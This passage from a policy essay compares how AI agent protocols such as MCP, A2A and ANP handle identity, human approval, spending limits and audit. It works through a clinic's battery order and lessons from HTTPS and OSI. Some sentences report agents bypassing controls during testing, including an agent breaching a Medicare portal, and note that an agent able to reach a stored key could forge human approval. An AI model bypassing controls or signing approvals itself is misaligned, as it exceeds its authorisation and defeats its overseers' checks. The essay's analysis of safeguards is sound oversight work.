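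Most of the output so far concerns identity. A concept paper on identifying and authorising agents drew more than 600 responses after its publication in February. In *Back to the Future*, a post of 27 August, Fisher (2026) argued that agents need a strong identity foundation. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese summary of the post, NIST warns against letting agents use a person's login and against relying on constant human approval. It describes an alternative in which someone approves a "flight plan" beforehand and software stops the agent if it departs from the plan. If the clinic's manager approved a plan for 400 batteries with standard delivery, the software would stop the agent from booking express delivery.

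*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October with ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and minimal, temporary and revocable access. The agent's actions should go into a record it can't alter, and people should become involved when the stakes are high. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully satisfy every principle. It plans demonstrations and then a detailed practice guide, and it passes what it learns to standards bodies.

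The NIST centre that leads the initiative and two US security agencies have also issued ten voluntary incident response practices for AI developers whose agents bypass controls during training or testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices include shutting down the unwanted behaviour, confirming containment before the agents resume work, and notifying the government. OpenAI's agent was in such a test when it breached the Medicare portal.

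None of this obliges MCP's maintainers to change anything. They could adopt NIST's principles, as could a supplier that wants to reassure its customers, but no rule requires companies to follow them.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, have started to develop standards specifically for AI agents. Bucknall and colleagues mention both efforts only briefly and deliberately leave geopolitics out of their study. But national interests are present, since NIST openly intends its initiative to preserve American leadership. Chinese companies also take part in the industry's own process. Huawei and Ant Group are gold members of the Agentic AI Foundation, where all gold members share a single seat.

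Companies may settle on a different standard before a formal standards body finishes its own, as happened with the rival to TCP/IP. Bucknall and colleagues advise policymakers to accept that standards can emerge this way and to judge claims of openness by how a project works in practice.

In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan also expects companies to build most of what agents need. Customers are more likely to use an agent if they can limit its spending, so its maker has a commercial reason to offer limits. Chan is less confident that companies will protect the public from failures that spread across many firms, or treat competitors' agents fairly. Chan argues that governments should watch for such problems, and could bring companies together or regulate them if evidence of failure appears. The only task Chan finds that clearly needs a government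 now is giving access to systems that verify official identity documents. The supplier's agent could then check an official business ID from the clinic's agent without relying on a private registry.

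## Should governance be written into the protocol or kept outside it?

Whoever controls a protocol's specification has to decide how much governance to put in it. A2A's maintainers, for example, could require every order to state a spending limit, or they could keep leaving limits to the firms that trade over A2A. Kang and Diponegoro examined five specifications as they stood in June 2026 and found almost no governance in any of them. They consider this a serious gap, while others think a protocol should do little and governance belongs outside it.

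### Six requirements and five protocols

Kang and Diponegoro derived their six requirements for joint decisions from parliamentary procedure, research on shared resources and electronic institutions, and rules for banks and AI developers. The table applies the requirements to their main example, in which five agents decide whether a proposed computer system meets a company's compliance rules.

| Requirement | What the protocol has to define | In the compliance decision |
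|---|---|---|
| Membership | How agents join, leave and receive roles | A moderator admits a security reviewer |
| Deliberation | How agents take turns to make, challenge and answer arguments | The reviewer objects that nobody has shown that stored data is encrypted |
| Voting | How separate positions become one decision | Each agent votes, and the votes stay sealed until all are in |
| Preserved dissent | How minority views stay in the result | The decision record includes the reviewer's objection |
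| Human escalation | When and how a decision goes to a person | If average confidence is below 0.6, a vice-president decides |
| Audit | A tamper-evident log from which others can reconstruct the decision | Each entry has a signature and a link to the entry before it |

A specification scores 2 for a requirement it fully defines, 1 for one it partly defines, and 0 otherwise, so the maximum is 12.

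| Protocol | Membership | Deliberation | Voting | Dissent | Escalation | Audit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A2A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ACP | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| ANP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ERC-8004 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The protocols earn several of these points through side effects of other features. ERC-8004 gets its audit point because a blockchain is hard to alter. A2A gets its membership point because directories can list Agent Cards, although A2A has no way to admit an agent to a group or remove it. Any of the protocols could carry a vote as ordinary text, but the receiving software would have no standard way to recognise it as a vote, count it, or reject a second one from the same agent.

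### Mistakes in the scores

The escalation column has the most questionable scores. Kang and Diponegoro define escalation as conditions and mechanisms for sending a decision to a person, and they award 1 point for partly meeting a requirement. An A2A task can pause until someone authorises the next step. This is a mechanism without fixed conditions, so it should earn 1 point, but Kang and Diponegoro give A2A 0 and do not discuss the pause. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, count human escalation among A2A's features.

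MCP's elicitation feature lets a server ask the user for input during a tool call. Kang and Diponegoro dismiss it because MCP has no mechanism for sending a decision to a person when confidence is low or risk is high. That is a good reason to withhold the second point but not the first. *Non-blocking human-in-the-loop agents* (Caldeira, 2026) reports that MCP's July 2026 version, which came out after Kang and Diponegoro's assessment, also lets agents pause for human approval without holding a connection open.

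The 0 for ANP is the hardest to defend. Kang and Diponegoro treat ANP as a system for routing messages, but Anbiaee and colleagues describe layers for identity, negotiating a message format, and finding agents and carrying out tasks. Under the *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (2025), a person must explicitly authorise high-risk operations, such as transferring funds or disclosing private information, and the user's agent must sign these requests with the humanAuthorization method. For low-risk operations, such as looking up public information, the agent can use its own key. ANP therefore has both a condition (high-risk operations need human approval) and a mechanism (the humanAuthorization signature). *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025) recommended checking humanAuthorization for sensitive actions more than a year before the matrix appeared.

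ACP, by contrast, gets credit for features that its own documents do not list. Kang and Diponegoro award it a point for deliberation because of negotiation messages such as "propose", "accept", "reject" and "counter", which they trace to FIPA-ACL. The project's main description, BeeAI's *Agent Communication Protocol (ACP)*, lists messages made of text, images or data; runs, which are single executions of an agent; and sessions, which preserve a conversation. It lists no negotiation messages. Besen and Gutowska write in *What is Agent Communication Protocol (ACP)?* that ACP standardises how agents communicate but does not manage coordination between them.

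ACP does have a pause, which Kang and Diponegoro do not mention. BeeAI's *Awaits* compares it to keeping a human in the loop but says another agent may answer instead. ACP's pause deserves the same partial credit as A2A's. Kang and Diponegoro's assessment also came ten months after ACP merged into A2A and the ACP team began winding down development (Blair and Segal, *ACP Joins Forces with A2A*, 2025). Kang and Diponegoro date A2A's move to the Linux Foundation to 2026, but InfoQ's *Google's Agent2Agent Protocol Enters the Linux Foundation* reported it in 2025.

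The scores in the audit column are inconsistent. MCP gets a point partly because its sessions track a connection, but ACP gets none for its message histories. MCP's maintainers have since removed those sessions.

Correcting these errors would change the protocols' ranking, but even generous corrections would leave each with 3 points or fewer. The main finding still holds because none of the five has a standard way to vote or preserve dissent.

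### What the requirements leave out

A purchase like the clinic's does not need a vote, and a vote could do harm. If the clinic's, supplier's and carrier's agents voted on express delivery, the two sellers could outvote the clinic on how to spend its money.

The clinic needs a spending limit, but the matrix has no column for one. Kang and Diponegoro assign payment to another layer and treat resource allocation as a result of governance, so a protocol could score 12 out of 12 and still have no field for the clinic's €20,000. Their argument that the six requirements are sufficient for governance seems wrong for any exchange in which one principal needs to restrict what others may do at its expense.

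The scores also cover only what a specification defines, not what companies can build on it. Amazon's AgentCore, a service for running agents, includes a registry, permission rules and activity logs, so a company that uses it can control which agents take part and later check what they did. Kang and Diponegoro still describe it as lacking governance features, though they acknowledge that practical governance can exist without support from the protocol. Their matrix therefore shows that firms have to supply most governance themselves, but not how many fail to do so.

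Other protocols fill some of the gaps. AG-UI connects agents to the screens people use. AG-UI's *Interrupts* describes a standard way to end a run when an agent needs human approval and start a new one with the answer. The reason for the interruption is free text, so software can show the purchasing manager the request but can't rely on that text to distinguish an overspend from a missing address.

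### Thin protocols and operators' rules

Supporters of thin protocols want a specification to cover only what agents need in order to communicate. Sharma, de Vos and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed case for this in *Collaborative Agentic AI Needs Interoperability Across Ecosystems*. They propose four building blocks: messaging, a shared description of how to interact, a way to remember past exchanges, and a way to find other agents. They would reuse existing web technology wherever possible.

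Sharma and colleagues worry mainly about incompatible systems. They point out that simple standards such as HTTP and the email protocols let independent developers add to a network without permission. A small common specification is also easier for many people to check for flaws. They criticise protocols that add features for hypothetical needs, such as LMOS, which builds a complete operating environment for language models.

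Their argument doesn't settle who sets the rules on authority. MCP and A2A mostly leave this to operators. Anthropic took that view when it told OX Security that the host application was responsible for safe configurations, and A2A's draft on approvals lets developers and credential issuers decide what an approval covers and how long it lasts. Xiong and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, write that MCP is not "a complete governance solution" and recommend that companies add explicit controls in the host application.

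Operators know their own needs in detail that a protocol's maintainers can't. A hospital that buys medicines, for example, needs different rules from a studio that buys stock photographs. A universal rule would probably be too strict for one and too loose for the other.

The weakness is that an operator's rules usually apply only to its own systems. Xiong and colleagues also discuss AGENTS.md, a file where developers write local rules for an agent, such as when to seek approval. The clinic could write "ask before accepting extra charges" in this file, but the supplier's agent would never read it.

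### Compulsory governance fields

Another option is to put a few governance fields in the protocol and require agents to process them. ANP's humanAuthorization works this way, at least on paper. Kang and Diponegoro urge designers to add governance features to MCP, A2A and their successors. They argue that standard fields would let different companies' software interpret the same rule and let auditors read everyone's records without a separate tool for each application.

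Bucknall and colleagues make a related argument about security. Free tools, safer defaults and government mandates can spread a safeguard, but only after someone has defined it and put it in the specification. For example, a government could not usefully require suppliers to respect a spending-limit field until the specification includes one.

A compulsory signature field does not guarantee that a human reviews each request. ANP requires a human signature for a transfer of funds, which could be a €20 parking fee or a €20,000 order. If the manager had to sign for every transfer, she would soon have too many requests to read carefully. The signature also shows only that the signer had the right key. If the clinic stored that key where its agent could reach it, the agent could sign for a transfer itself, and the supplier would receive a valid authorisation that no human had seen.

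Maintainers can also require the wrong thing. MCP still supports dynamic client registration, despite its poor record, to stay compatible with older software, and a badly designed spending field could last just as long.

### A separate governance layer

Kang and Diponegoro also conclude that governance needs its own layer rather than another feature in existing protocols. MCP and A2A would keep carrying messages, while a second set of rules would determine who may take part and what they may do. They think parts of this layer could begin as A2A extensions, but they consider MCP a poor base because each agent in a group would have to act as both client and server. ERC-8004 would be too slow and expensive because every step would go on a blockchain.

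Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, propose a layer that deals with trust instead of voting. It has four parts:

- Identity: a card with separate signatures for an agent's developer, code, operator and setting. An attacker who took over the operator's system still couldn't pass off different code as the original.
- Discovery: a signed credential for each skill or tool that the agent advertises, so that other agents don't have to rely on its own description.
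- Trust negotiation: permissions that can only become narrower on the way from the developer to the running agent. A careless change to a company's policy software can't give the agent more than its credentials allow.
- Accountability: a linked log of the agent's actions, signed with a protected key.

This would suit the clinic better than a voting system, because the supplier's agent could prove it had authority to add up to €2,000 for delivery. But Zou and colleagues present a framework and leave detailed proofs, performance tests and reports from real use to later papers. They moved away from their earlier blockchain design because of the delays and fees, and because all participants had to share a ledger.

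In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) proposes a much larger framework, based on the sociologist Talcott Parsons's view that every society has to secure resources, pursue shared goals, coordinate its members and preserve its values. Ruan divides each function into the same four, which gives 16 kinds of institution, then divides each of those the same way to get 64 items to check. Ruan applied the list to OpenClaw, an open ecosystem in which people run their own agents and share skills for them, and found at most 19% of the items, or about 12.

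That figure depends heavily on the theory and on a series of yes-or-no judgements, and Ruan gives a range of 17% to 30%. One of the sixteen institutions is "kinship and socialization", which a market for batteries probably doesn't need. Ruan argues more persuasively that institutions are easier to set up while agents' dealings are still simple, before bad habits become hard to change. Ruan also concedes that deceptive agents would try to get around institutions, so the design can't rely on voluntary compliance.

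*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) turns part of this into a technical proposal called NetX. Because one agent often plans a task, carries it out and judges the result, NetX would divide these powers among three parts. The first would write the rules for a task, the second would do the work inside a protected area of a processor, and the third would check the result before anyone released it or did anything irreversible. In the clinic's case, the checker could compare €21,500 with the €20,000 limit before the carrier's booking became final.

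Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, and the system would run on the foundation's blockchain with its own token, $NETX, so Ruan has an interest in the answer. The main example, settling payments between countries, is a design exercise, not a record of actual use. It also depends on the kind of infrastructure that Zou and colleagues gave up.

The proposed governance layers do different things. A company that installed InterSAGE would still have no standard way to vote, and a company with Kang and Diponegoro's features would still have no spending limits. Companies would have to agree on a layer as well as a protocol, and several incompatible layers could recreate the interoperability problem that protocols were meant to solve.

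### Contracts and law

Writers on agent protocols seldom argue that governance should rest mainly on contracts and law, but many institutions rely on them. Under AP2, payment networks decide who bears a disputed charge. UNCITRAL's Model Law attributes the actions of automated systems to the people who use them. Amazon invokes its conditions of use against shopping agents it does not want.

The main advantage of keeping governance outside the protocol is that a contract binds a supplier whether or not its software has the right field. The clinic and the supplier can write one sentence saying that delivery includes express service, and a court can interpret it if an unexpected case arises. They can also change the sentence without waiting for a new version of A2A. For those who never agreed to anything, such as Services Australia in the Medicare breach, law may be the only protection.

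Contracts usually provide a remedy only after the money is gone, however, and few clinics would sue over €1,500. A court would also need to know who approved the charge, and that evidence may be missing if nobody designed the messages to record it. Contracts therefore work better if the protocol carries some information about authority.

### The slow spread of HTTPS

Supporters of early action often compare agent protocols to the web. HTTP became a standard in 1996 without encryption, so someone on the route between a browser and a website could read or alter the traffic. HTTPS, the encrypted version, became a standard only four years later, in 2000. Yet Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted HTTP by default, and most smaller ones did not support HTTPS at all.

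Websites needed a certificate to use HTTPS, but certificates cost money and were difficult to install, and a site without one usually suffered no direct loss. Payment sites were the main exception, because the card industry required them to use encryption. Other sites followed after a service called Let's Encrypt made certificates cheaper and simpler to obtain, browsers began to warn users about insecure pages, and the US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016.

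Other safeguards have spread even more slowly:

- DNSSEC adds signatures to the directory that translates website names into numerical addresses, so that an attacker can't quietly substitute a false address. It dates from 2005, and adoption is still below 10%.
- RPKI helps networks verify the routes that others announce for internet traffic. It reached 50% coverage only recently.

In both cases, coordination was a large part of the difficulty. A network that checks routes gains little if other networks don't publish the data needed to check them.

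Bucknall and colleagues expect agent protocols to have the same trouble. One of OX Security's proposed fixes for MCP would have stopped every existing local server from starting until its developer published a new description file and host applications added support for it. Each additional server makes such a change harder. Bucknall and colleagues stress that they have shown only that the conditions for a security deficit in MCP exist, not that it already has one.

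This history supports acting early, but it doesn't show that governance has to go inside the protocol. HTTPS runs HTTP over a separate encryption layer, which is closer to what Zou and colleagues propose than to adding a new field to the protocol. DNSSEC has had a published specification for two decades, but most of the internet still doesn't use it. Adoption seems to depend most on whether a safeguard is easy to deploy, switched on by default and compulsory for someone.

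Encryption is also easier to standardise than governance. Almost every website needs the same thing from encryption, and a browser can check whether a connection is encrypted. But firms need different spending limits, and a browser could not detect that €20,000 is too high for the clinic.

The web might also have grown more slowly or lost to a simpler rival if it had required encryption from the start, though nobody can test this. A hobbyist in 1996 who had to buy and install a certificate might have given up.

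An earlier change went much faster. On 1 January 1983, the ARPANET, the US military research network from which the internet grew, permanently switched off its old protocol, leaving only TCP/IP. The network was small and had a single sponsor that could require the change. Agent protocols have no such sponsor, but they may still be young enough for large changes. MCP's maintainers replaced its core design 20 months after launch, and A2A seems to have far more supporters than live connections between companies.

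### How a complete specification lost

Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a rival to TCP/IP, is a warning against trying to settle everything in advance. Its committees wrote the specification before anyone had working software, and it failed despite support from the European Community, national telephone authorities, and large manufacturers including IBM and DEC. Sharma and colleagues cite it as a reason not to impose a single protocol on everyone.

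Some governance proposals resemble OSI more than others. Ruan's NetX paper describes more than sixty specialised institutions, and its central example is hypothetical. InterSAGE is narrower, but it too was proposed before its performance was tested. A single field indicating whether extra charges need approval would resemble OSI much less, especially if several companies tried it before the maintainers made it compulsory.

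OSI's history also shows the limits of legal mandates. Governments in the US and Europe required the use of OSI for a time, but those mandates faded as TCP/IP spread. The later US mandate for HTTPS did help, likely in part because websites could already buy certificates and browsers already supported encryption. A law that required agents to use an unfinished governance layer would probably fade as the OSI mandates did.

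TCP/IP is evidence for both sides. It won because it was simple and it worked, but engineers have spent decades making up for its lack of security. X.509, the digital certificate format that HTTPS uses, survives from the OSI effort. Part of an ambitious governance layer, such as InterSAGE's narrowing permissions, could similarly outlive the rest.

### What would change for the clinic

The table applies each approach to the clinic's €3,500 express charge and assumes that it works as its supporters intend.

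| Approach | What happens to the express charge | What the clinic still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Thin protocol, operators' rules | The clinic's gateway allows the €18,000 order but never sees the booking | The supplier having its own rule about extra charges |
| Compulsory field | The order says that extra charges need approval, so the supplier's agent has to ask before booking | The supplier's software obeying the field |
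| Separate governance layer | The carrier's credential allows only €2,000, so the clinic's system refuses the charge | All three firms using the same layer, and the carrier submitting the charge before it sets off |
| Contracts and law | The lorry leaves, but the supplier can't pass on a charge that the clinic didn't approve | A clear clause, and evidence of who approved what |

A compulsory field could state the clinic's limit of €20,000. The supplier's agent could then check the total itself, but the clinic would have to reveal its limit. The field could instead say only that extra charges need approval, which would keep the limit private. The supplier's agent would then pause and report the charge, and the clinic's agent would check the new total and either refuse or ask the manager.

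The approval field seems better for this purchase. A2A already has the pause, so the maintainers would mainly need to define what counts as an extra charge and require the supplier's agent to impose the same condition on the carrier's agent. The clinic could add a threshold, such as €100, so that nobody has to approve small charges like parking fees. The clinic would still control the amounts, as supporters of thin protocols want.

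The field would also make it easier to enforce a contract under which the supplier pays for any charge it accepts without approval. If the supplier's agent ignored the field, the clinic might recover its money by pointing to two messages instead of reconstructing what three agents did.

The case for building voting and preserved dissent into the core of A2A is weaker. Kang and Diponegoro found that fourteen months after A2A launched, nobody had proposed a governance extension, even though anyone can write one. They suggest that developers may have overlooked the need, but it is also possible that few companies want their agents to vote yet.
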